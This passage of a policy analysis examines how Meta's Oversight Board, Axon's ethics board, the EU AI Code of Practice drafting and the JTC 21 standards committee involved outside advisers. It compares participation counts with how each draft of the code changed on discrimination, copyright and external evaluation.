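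The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Facebook had told the board that cross-check affected a small number of decisions. The board learned from journalists and a whistleblower's leaked documents that it covered millions of accounts, much as OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The board admits in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

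### Who counts the recommendations

The commonly quoted figures for Meta's compliance, 74% to 80%, come from the board and from Meta, and they measure different things.

| Who counted | Date | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report | August 2025 | 74% of 317 | Carried out, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Oversight Board, five-year review | December 2025 | 75% of more than 300 | Described simply as "implemented" |
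| Meta | 31 December 2025 | 80% of 326 | Meta will carry it out, or is exploring whether it can |
| Oversight Board, published proof only | August 2025 | 107 of 315, or 34% | Fully or partly carried out, as published information shows |

The last row adds together two figures from a table in the board's annual report: the 60 recommendations that Meta had demonstrably carried out and the 47 it had partly carried out. Another 89 were in progress. For 47 more, Meta said it had done the work or already did it, but published nothing to prove this. Meta had declined, omitted or reframed the remaining 72. The four favourable categories come to 77% of the table, slightly more than the headline figure. The five-year review's claim that Meta has "implemented" 75% is much too generous by the board's own standard. MediaPost repeated the claim.

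The Oversight Board and Meta both have an interest in a high count of implemented recommendations. The board's count comes from a committee of its own members, who use published and internal Meta data (*Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*). To their credit, they also publish the breakdown, which undercuts the headline figure. Meta's latest figure, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, is less useful because Meta counts a promise to look into something as a success.

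For example, in January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board responded that April with 17 recommendations (The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025)). One was to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and a year later it was still assessing, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. Deleting a word is not technically difficult. This recommendation appears to count towards the 80% under Meta's definition.

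Even an accurate count of completed recommendations would not measure the board's influence. It would include cases where Meta was already doing what the board asked, and it would count a small clarification as much as a new policy.

### What the board has changed on AI-generated posts

The board's clearest success on AI came from a case about an altered video of President Biden. The board recommended labelling most AI-generated or altered content instead of removing it, and Meta began adding labels in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook. They clicked through for an explanation on about 6 million of those, or fewer than 2%.

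Later requests were less successful. On 8 May 2026 Meta answered seven recommendations, nearly all about AI-generated content, and accepted none in full. It agreed to carry out three in part, including one to add provenance information and invisible watermarks to everything its own AI tools make. It was assessing two, said it already did one, and refused to write a separate rule for AI-generated content.

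A binding ruling can cover very little, as a case from September 2026 shows. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. Two people, including the councillor, reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed it. When the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rules and did not need an AI label. The board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech against refugees.

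By then the video was ten months old, and the album containing it had received a little over 5,000 views. The board advised Meta to use stronger labels, slow the spread of deceptive AI content and punish repeat offenders more heavily. This advice is the part of the decision that could affect other councillors, but Meta may refuse all of it. Bell (2026) reported for Engadget that the board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

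A minority of the members thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views rather than refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. So some of Meta's refusals may reflect reasonable disagreement, and a low acceptance rate doesn't prove bad faith.

### What resignation achieves

In the cheap-talk model, an adviser with an interest in the outcome has trouble being believed because giving advice requires no sacrifice. But an adviser who resigns over an objection gives up the seat and any chance of affecting the next decision, so the objection is probably sincere.

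Resignation is a good way for panel members to inform outsiders. Axon's dispute with its ethics board became a national news story, and the public learned about a vote that the company could otherwise have kept private. The effect of the resignations on Axon is harder to establish, because the company paused the drones in the same few days, while board members and many others were publicly criticising the plan. That criticism might have been enough to cause the pause without the resignations.

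An adviser's leverage depends on how much the company needs the adviser's name. Axon sells to police forces, which answer to city councils, and a respected ethics board probably helped with those sales. The Partnership on AI had many other members when Access Now left. Meta, if Platformer's sources are right, was already considering doing without its board. In January 2025 a spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of critics, said that the official board "should resign en masse" (Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025)). That would have freed Meta from the board's binding rulings and from paying for more of them.

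Members can also use resignation as leverage only once, and it changes who is left on the panel. After the nine departures, Axon created a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, which the old board had persuaded the company not to use in 2019. The members who had resigned over drones could criticise the test publicly, but they were no longer on a board where they could try to stop it. They might have failed anyway, since face recognition had improved and some of Axon's competitors had not held back.

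### The case for staying

The best argument for remaining on a panel is that a private adviser hears about plans while they can still change, unlike a critic who first sees the product at launch. OpenAI consulted several future council members informally before it launched parental controls. It says they helped decide which controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

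Aghion and Tirole's model partly supports this. Managers have less reason to hide things from people who cannot overrule them and, by extension, from people who do not talk to reporters. The public learned a lot about OpenAI's council from the leak about the January meeting, but the leak may also have made the company more careful about what it shows the members in future.

The Oversight Board is the best-documented example of panel members staying rather than resigning. Despite its sceptical title, Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) found that the Board had achieved meaningful independence, brought about real reforms and exposed processes that were otherwise completely opaque. Published proof of implementation exists for 107 of the Board's recommendations, a modest share of the total, but no group that resigned from a panel has a comparable record.

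When a company takes advice privately, it benefits publicly from the adviser's reputation, but outsiders can't see what influence the adviser gets in return. In 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board for guidance on content about the war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request weeks later, citing safety concerns. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* considered the situation no-win for Meta, but pointed out that Russia had been threatening platforms' employees long before Meta asked. The public knew about the reversal only because the request had been public. A company could drop a private adviser from a decision in the same way without anyone outside noticing.

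Advisers who negotiate their terms before they join can object publicly without having to resign. DeepMind's reviewers could publish criticism and keep their seats, and Meta must reply publicly to its board within 60 days. OpenAI has announced neither right for its Expert Council, so a member who wants to make an objection public has to leak it or resign.

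## Who gets a seat: counts of members, meetings and comments

Public bodies usually leave some record of who took part, such as a membership list, an agenda or a file of written comments, whereas companies can keep their advisers' work private. Researchers and campaigners use these public records to measure access. They sort participants by whom they represent (developers, other businesses, universities, civil society or governments) and compare each group's share of seats, speaking time and private meetings with officials.

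These shares can lead to opposite conclusions. If 199 parents and one bus company attend a school's open meeting about a new bus contract, the parents have 99.5% of the seats. If only the company's director also has lunch with the head teacher every week, the company has all the private meetings. Both figures are correct, so the conclusion depends largely on what is counted.

### Counting the Code of Practice

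The AI Office ran the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. To write the text, it appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The participants then worked in four groups, and the Commission let them comment during each meeting or in writing within two weeks.

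Developers could do all of this and also talk directly with the chairs at separate workshops in every round of drafting. The Commission's reason was that the code is mainly addressed to developers, who have to follow it. The AI Act also distinguishes between developers, whom the AI Office may invite to help draw up a code, and civil society, academics and others, who may support the process.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the fullest account of who got in. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and they relied on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers they had seen. They report that nearly 400 organisations took part, and that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developer workshops, which implies a little over 30 invitees.

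| What is counted | Developers' share |
|---|---|
| Organisations in the whole process | Roughly 30 of nearly 400, or about 8% |
| Organisations in the developer workshops | All of them |
| Chairs and vice-chairs | None of 13 |

Google relied on the first row when it complained to the Commission, in a private meeting in January 2025, that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The campaigners relied on the second row when they called the participation of civil society a Potemkin exercise. The third row doesn't support either side much, because no developer's employee drafted the text, but the developers met the drafters in the workshops.

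Google had a point about the large meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through an app called Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Thirty developers could not outvote 350 other organisations, though those 350 were not all on the other side, since they included European companies and small businesses as well as rights groups. The winning questions only got an answer, and insiders told the campaigners that officials sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments, but they could react with emojis.

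The workshops gave each developer much more time to talk. If an hour-long session were divided equally, each turn would last 3.6 seconds with 1,000 people and two minutes with 30 companies.

The missing minutes are probably the more serious problem. The Commission held the workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, and promised to give all participants high-level minutes. Insiders told the campaigners that the other participants never received them. A rights group can't correct developers' claims about a proposed test without knowing what those claims were. In Krishna and Morgan's model, opposing experts keep each other honest only because each can respond to what the other has told the official.

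The European Commission was more open about a later code on labelling AI-generated content, publishing the working groups' minutes and a list of participants. During the drafting of the earlier code, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

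Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said officials at the workshop told them that only minor changes were still possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

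The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, a Euronews report (Kroet, 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the workshops. It may have meant that everybody's comments counted equally once received, but that would be a claim about influence, which can't be tested with an attendance list. Private meetings are even harder to count. Leading American companies also had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a critical commentary from Tech Policy Press.

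### Fewer comments with each draft

Written comments were the only route open to everyone on the same terms, and people used it less as drafting went on. The Commission holds about 229 general feedback forms on the second draft and 158 on the third, a fall of 31%. For the working group on assessing systemic risks, the number fell from about 150 to 107, or 29%.

The totals don't show who stopped commenting. Some participants may have stopped because they were satisfied, or because they thought their earlier comments had made no difference. Small organisations may also have run out of time, since many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before the AI Office had circulated the document under discussion. The third draft came nearly a month late and without notice. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has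 its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the process as inclusive saw its speed and the technical knowledge it required as barriers.

Sorting the forms by sender could show whether the burden of taking part caused the drop in comments. It would be the likely cause if developers sent as many comments on the third draft as on the second while campaign groups sent half as many. It would be a poor explanation if every group's comments fell by about 30%.

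Developers kept their access after the code was drafted. Companies that signed it now have a Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to keep the code's application consistent, and the European Commission publishes its members' names. The questions left to such a group can matter a lot. For example, a developer that promises to test a model "adequately" will care more about how officials interpret that word than about most of the arguments over the draft.

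### The consultants who ran the meetings

The AI Office also hired contractors, whom a count of participants leaves out. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to the campaigners' sources, they collected questions before meetings and reviewed or summarised the written comments. Anyone who summarises 229 forms for 13 busy experts has a good deal of real authority over what those experts learn.

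All three had ties to developers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the code. Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

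None of this shows that anyone slanted a summary. Comparing the summaries with the original comments would be a better test of that than a list of clients. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors' own interests as consultants. He asked whether the firms had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone declined to say what work it did, and the other two firms did not reply.

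In June 2025 the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. It is unclear what became of the complaint. According to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, in spring 2026 Anjinho listed three open inquiries on AI, none of them about the consultants.

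One of the three concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, including in reporting energy use. Anjinho closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to meet the act's objectives on energy data (the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). That inquiry was about what the code contains, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about who helped prepare the code.

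### Who sits on Europe's AI standards committee

The members of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes standards for the AI Act, are much harder to count than the Code's participants. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, and their code of conduct restricts members from revealing who else takes part. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members.

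| Whom they work for | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on it, and Amazon had two. More than half of the corporate representatives were European, but most European companies had only one.

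The Commission estimated that more than 200 experts were involved, so the campaigners' list is missing more than a quarter of them. Relying on LinkedIn could easily distort the proportions, though the campaigners saw no reason to think it would. A consultant looking for clients has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance. In January 2025 it told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority, which it considered natural for highly technical work. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The reply does not give the number of members who answered, and the results are on a platform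 that requires a login.

The two claims could both be true of the same people, though the committee's membership may have changed. The campaigners' list includes 65 people (45%) from outside companies and consultancies. If the 24 consultants describe themselves as independent, the figure rises to 89 (62%). Which side has the majority therefore depends on how the consultants are classified. A self-employed engineer with no AI clients should not be in the same category as a consultant whom a developer pays to attend, but consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

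### Who votes, and what it costs to take part

National delegations matter more for votes than the committee's membership does. Each national standards body forms its position in a "mirror committee", and its delegation then votes on strategic decisions and drafts. Only a few countries publish who sits on these committees. Industry made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British one and 58% of the Dutch one, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

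A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office, while a small German company can normally join only the German one. According to the press release, Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations. These posts give Microsoft some influence over how the three national positions are formed, but not three votes, because a head of delegation must present the agreed national position.

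Members normally pay a fee to their national body and cover their own travel and hotels. The time required is often a bigger burden. One expert from a non-profit told the campaigners that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation described gathering feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job.

The EU helps fund four organisations that have a legal right to take part in European standard-setting on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, though without a vote.

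| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

These grants come to about €4.2 million and cover standards of every kind, from toys to building materials, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offset costs for the organisations, but that the organisations still struggled with long processes and fragmented participation in national bodies.

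They are a small minority by head count, but some of them have more say than their share of members. Whoever runs a meeting can have more influence than several people who only attend. Small Business Standards convenes the working group for standards on risk management and quality management, and a convenor decides when the group has reached consensus. The trade unions lead the inclusiveness task group that produced the Commission's preferred figure. ANEC has experts in every working group.

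### The Ombudsman's inquiry into standards

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards, which the Commission formally recognises, are part of EU law and that the public should know who writes them. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, with published affiliations and minutes and a requirement that consultants disclose their clients.

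The Commission replied that it did not have the list and so could not publish it. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Seven officials are registered as observers and attend meetings, yet the department responsible said it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The Commission also argued that drafts have no legal effect until it formally recognises them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

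The main argument was over conflicts of interest. The Commission said that members of its expert groups must declare that they have none, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of the expertise it needs most. That is a fair objection to one of the proposed rules but not to the others, because a developer's engineer could stay on the committee while the public learned who employs them.

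EU judges have ruled that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished standards. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, noted that the judges had not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to push them to be more transparent and made several suggestions. Her finding that the Commission broke no rules does not contradict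 the campaigners' complaint that the rules are too weak.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, along with new transparency requirements, according to a Romanian news report, Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). The proposal would also cut the average time to write a standard from about six years to four. The two aims could conflict, since a faster process is harder for an organisation with one overworked expert to follow. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal.

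### Government panels

Members of government-appointed panels are the easiest to count, because governments usually announce their names. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a high-level expert group of 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. It included employees of Google and IBM as well as academics, consumer advocates and trade unionists, so the rules for expert groups did not keep industry out. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in 2019 that it had only four ethicists and that industry dominated the rest.

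The two bodies that now advise on the AI Act have different membership rules. The Scientific Panel excludes developers' employees, so a table of its members' current employers would show no developers. The table would need separate columns for former jobs, research grants and shares to show other ties to developers. The AI Act requires the Advisory Forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The three standards organisations with permanent seats on the Forum are hard to classify. They are non-profits, but companies do much of the work on their committees.

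In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Thirteen of them (59%) ran companies. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, which use AI but don't build advanced models. The other nine were public officials, academics, and leaders of civil-rights and policy groups. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025, so the board's members served for less than nine months.

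That February, the US government had also launched a consortium on AI safety with more than 200 member organisations. As with the Code of Practice, developers were a small fraction of the larger body, the consortium, but a large part of the smaller one, the board.

Sometimes one person is appointed instead of a panel, as in 2026, when the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, its special envoy for industrial AI. Four civil society organisations complained about conflicts of interest, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026). Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said in a statement quoted in Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth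 of shares in AI companies. The Commission answered that it had put specific safeguards in place, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put robust safeguards in place*. Snabe's role is to promote AI in European industry rather than to oversee developers, which makes his business background more understandable but does not settle the question about the shares.

### Seats without influence, and influence without seats

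A member list includes many people who do little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of its work and at most five write the standards. Another expert remembered a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same point, and later realised they all had the same line manager. Counting those people by nationality would miss that they shared an employer.

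Even a majority does not always win. When JTC 21 needed a standard on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, American technology companies pushed it to adopt the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both committees. The Commission rejected that standard as unsuitable. The standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. After a dispute that took up more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

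The result, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act that the Commission formally recognised, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December. So the companies did not get the standard they had asked for, even though campaigners had counted a corporate majority. They may still have shaped the replacement, since a Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also the editor of JTC 21's version.

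Counts of private meetings have similar limits. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, found that nearly 94% of recorded lobbying encounters on the EU's data-centre policy involved corporate interests, according to *No evidence of a scandal* (2026), a statement from the European Environmental Bureau, another campaign group. That policy concerns buildings and energy rather than the oversight of AI models. The figure also doesn't show whether officials turned campaigners away or few campaigners asked to meet them.

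Some of the pressure on the Code of Practice came from outside the drafting process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. The code was voluntary, and Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the developers refused to sign it, so officials would concede enough to get their signatures. When Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, walked out, the drafting continued without it. Officials had much more reason to listen to a company whose signature they needed, whether or not it attended the workshops.

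## Whose requests end up in the rules: comparing drafts and submissions

When officials publish successive drafts of a rule and groups submit written requests, researchers can compare the two to see whose requests officials accepted, which an attendance list cannot show. The usual measure is preference attainment, or how close the final decision is to what a group asked for.

### Measuring the distance

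Suppose officials are writing a rule on testing AI models, and a researcher rates each version for strictness from 0 to 100. The first draft scores 80. A firm wants 20, a campaign group wants 100, and the final text scores 50. The distance between the text and the firm's preferred score falls from 60 to 30, while the group's distance rises from 20 to 50. The firm did much better than the group, even though it did not get the 20 it wanted.

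The numbers would be the same if the firm had never written a letter and a new minister had wanted lighter rules. The campaign group may even have had more influence than the firm. If the minister had planned to go down to 10 and the group's protests stopped the cuts at 50, the group moved the text by 40 points, but the measure still counts this as a defeat.

Groups can also ask for more than they want. A firm that would settle for 20 but asks for 0 ends up 50 points from the final text instead of 30, so a researcher who looks only at final distances will think it did badly. The change in distance from draft to final text is a safer measure, because the text moves 30 points closer to the firm's stated position either way.

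### Illegal discrimination in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice suits this method because its drafters published each version and some of the companies' lobbying papers leaked. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, that the models' developers would have to assess. These were cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, mass manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination, which could happen if many organisations used the same biased model to make important decisions about people.

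Google and Microsoft sent EU member states confidential papers asking for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies used identical wording. The third draft of the Code of Practice made the change, requiring developers to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act gives discrimination as an example of a systemic risk. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also protested. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text names four risks that need particular attention, and discrimination is not one of them.

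Measured by strictness, the change is a clear and lasting win for the two companies. The identical wording is good evidence that they coordinated, but it does not show that they caused the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate. A neutral lawyer could have removed discrimination from the list for that reason, although the Act also mentions discrimination, which is a reason to keep it.

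The politics had changed as well. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the code, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". She may have been responding to the companies, which would mean they had influence through her. But she may instead have been following the Commission's wider plan to cut regulation, in which case the drafters might have weakened the list even if Google and Microsoft had submitted nothing.

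Developers did not all want the same list of risks. Hugging Face took part in the developers' workshops but still objected to the risks selected in the third draft. It wanted companies to be able to focus on more immediate concerns rather than predict the technology years ahead (Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*).

### Copyright: wins and losses in one chapter

Developers often train models on datasets that someone else collected. The second draft would have required them to ask the supplier of a private dataset for assurances that the data complied with copyright law, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. Without good assurances, they would have had to analyse random samples of the data. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof.

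The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reduced this measure to reasonable efforts to find out only whether the supplier's web crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. A developer could do this by reading the supplier's website. The final text dropped the measure. In Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers argue that the gap could let unlawful material enter training data unnoticed.

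The companies had asked for a weaker measure and the drafters deleted it, but the companies' lobbying may not have been the only reason. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair was thinking of deleting the measure because every category of stakeholder had criticised it. COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, so it has no obvious reason to excuse the developers. By March the measure was so weak that rightsholders may have seen little in it worth defending. A researcher who scored only the deletion would miss that both sides disliked the deleted version.

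Developers lost the dispute over copyright opt-outs. EU law lets copyright owners forbid the mining of their works by saying so in a machine-readable form such as robots.txt. The drafters had insisted that the code could require only "best efforts" for forms other than robots.txt. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders both disagreed, and the final text commits developers to identify and comply with other suitable methods that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use.

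The rule on pirate websites changed in a similar way. The third draft required developers only to make reasonable efforts to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities had recognised as pirate sites. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish group that represents rightsholders, complained that developers could keep scraping most other pirate sites because lawsuits take so long (Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*). According to Digital Watch, the final version requires developers to exclude infringing sites instead of just trying to.

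COMMUNIA writes that the drafters "finally answered our calls" on opt-outs. That may be right, but a match between a request and the draft doesn't by itself prove influence, whether a campaign group is claiming credit or blaming a company. Rightsholders had made the same request and could also claim credit.

Copyright owners failed to restore the second draft's commitment that developers would publish how they respect opt-outs. The third draft committed developers only to reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders get this information, and the final text kept the weaker version. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaigners that if authors cannot see which works a company used, they cannot complain or check whether it respected their opt-outs.

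Comparisons like these need checking against the drafts. The third draft kept a prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" for all but open-source models (European Commission), although Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that it had become a promise of reasonable efforts. The "reasonable efforts" clause replaced a separate requirement that developers make best efforts to stop models from reproducing the works they trained on. That change still weakened the rules, but by less than Corporate Europe Observatory described.

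### Outside evaluation survives

Outside evaluation has the longest history of the three issues. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to involve independent experts in checking the most capable models, and Microsoft lobbied to "remov[e] references to independent experts", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The duties in the final Act require developers to evaluate their models but do not mention outsiders, so for a while they matched Microsoft's request.

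The first draft of the code brought the idea back, committing developers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office (The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*). In the second draft, developers needed outside assessors only if they could not show that a model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if they lacked the expertise to assess it themselves. They could still use their own staff if a good-faith search turned up no qualified assessor.

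In the second draft, the drafters explained most of their changes, which makes it unusually helpful for understanding their motives. Developers had told them that the market for outside testing was immature, that the measure was onerous, and that it could become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted stricter, mandatory tests. The drafters wrote that they had limited the duty to specific cases and had made clear that developers could reject an assessor's advice. These explanations show that the drafters gave weight to developers' objections. But they are the drafters' own account, and people rarely write that they gave in to pressure.

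An explanation for a change to a draft is most useful when it includes the argument behind the change. An earlier draft rule would have made developers send the AI Office the same risk report they used for internal decisions. Critics warned that company lawyers might then require strict approval before staff could research dangers. The drafters dropped the rule and asked only for the reasoning behind decisions. A disinterested expert might also raise this objection, and outsiders can judge it for themselves.

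The second draft required an outside assessment only under certain conditions. The third required one before release unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe", which sounds a little stricter, but LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the change as narrowing third-party evaluations. Two careful researchers could therefore disagree about whether the change made the rule stricter or weaker.

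Drafters then discussed removing the external evaluation requirement, but it survived, and *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that it is mandatory. The exemptions cover models already proven comparably safe and cases where the developer cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions (*Pre-deployment External Safety Testing*, Future of Life Institute, 2025). Such access could reduce the knowledge asymmetry much more than another seat at a meeting would.

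Companies that asked in spring 2025 for the clause to be deleted were unsuccessful. The success of the campaigners and academics who defended it is hard to count using preference attainment, because they ended up with roughly what they had at the start.

The history of this clause also includes a misleading match. In August 2023 the US government suggested that the AI Act's experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". Sixteen months later, the code's second draft asked for assessors with "sufficient levels of independence". The US suggestion may have influenced this wording, but "sufficient" is one of the most common words in European law.

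### The score depends on when the counting stops

| Issue | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination | Developers must assess it | Consider it in some cases | Not among the four named risks |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | Seek assurances, or sample the data | Try to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | Deleted |
| Pirate websites | Reasonable measures against well-known ones | Reasonable efforts, only for officially recognised ones | Must exclude them |
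| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts | Best efforts | Must comply with suitable ones |
| Telling people how opt-outs are respected | Must publish | Reasonable measures to let rightsholders find out | Same as third draft |
| Outside evaluation | Required in certain cases | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with two exemptions |

Between the second and third drafts, four of the six measures moved towards developers and none clearly moved away. The third draft also dropped all of the code's performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The campaigners published their investigation at about this point, before the final text, and concluded that large technology companies had weakened the code. From the third draft to the final text, only one measure moved further towards developers,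 and two moved away from them.

These six are a selection, so the count is not a success rate for the whole code. They include the subjects that campaigners and lawyers wrote most about, but a dull clause that nobody outside the companies noticed could have mattered more. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft alone, while the leaked papers come from a few companies.

### Who signed

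The final code came out on 10 July 2025. Developers that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). By 30 July, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web summary of the process. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means.

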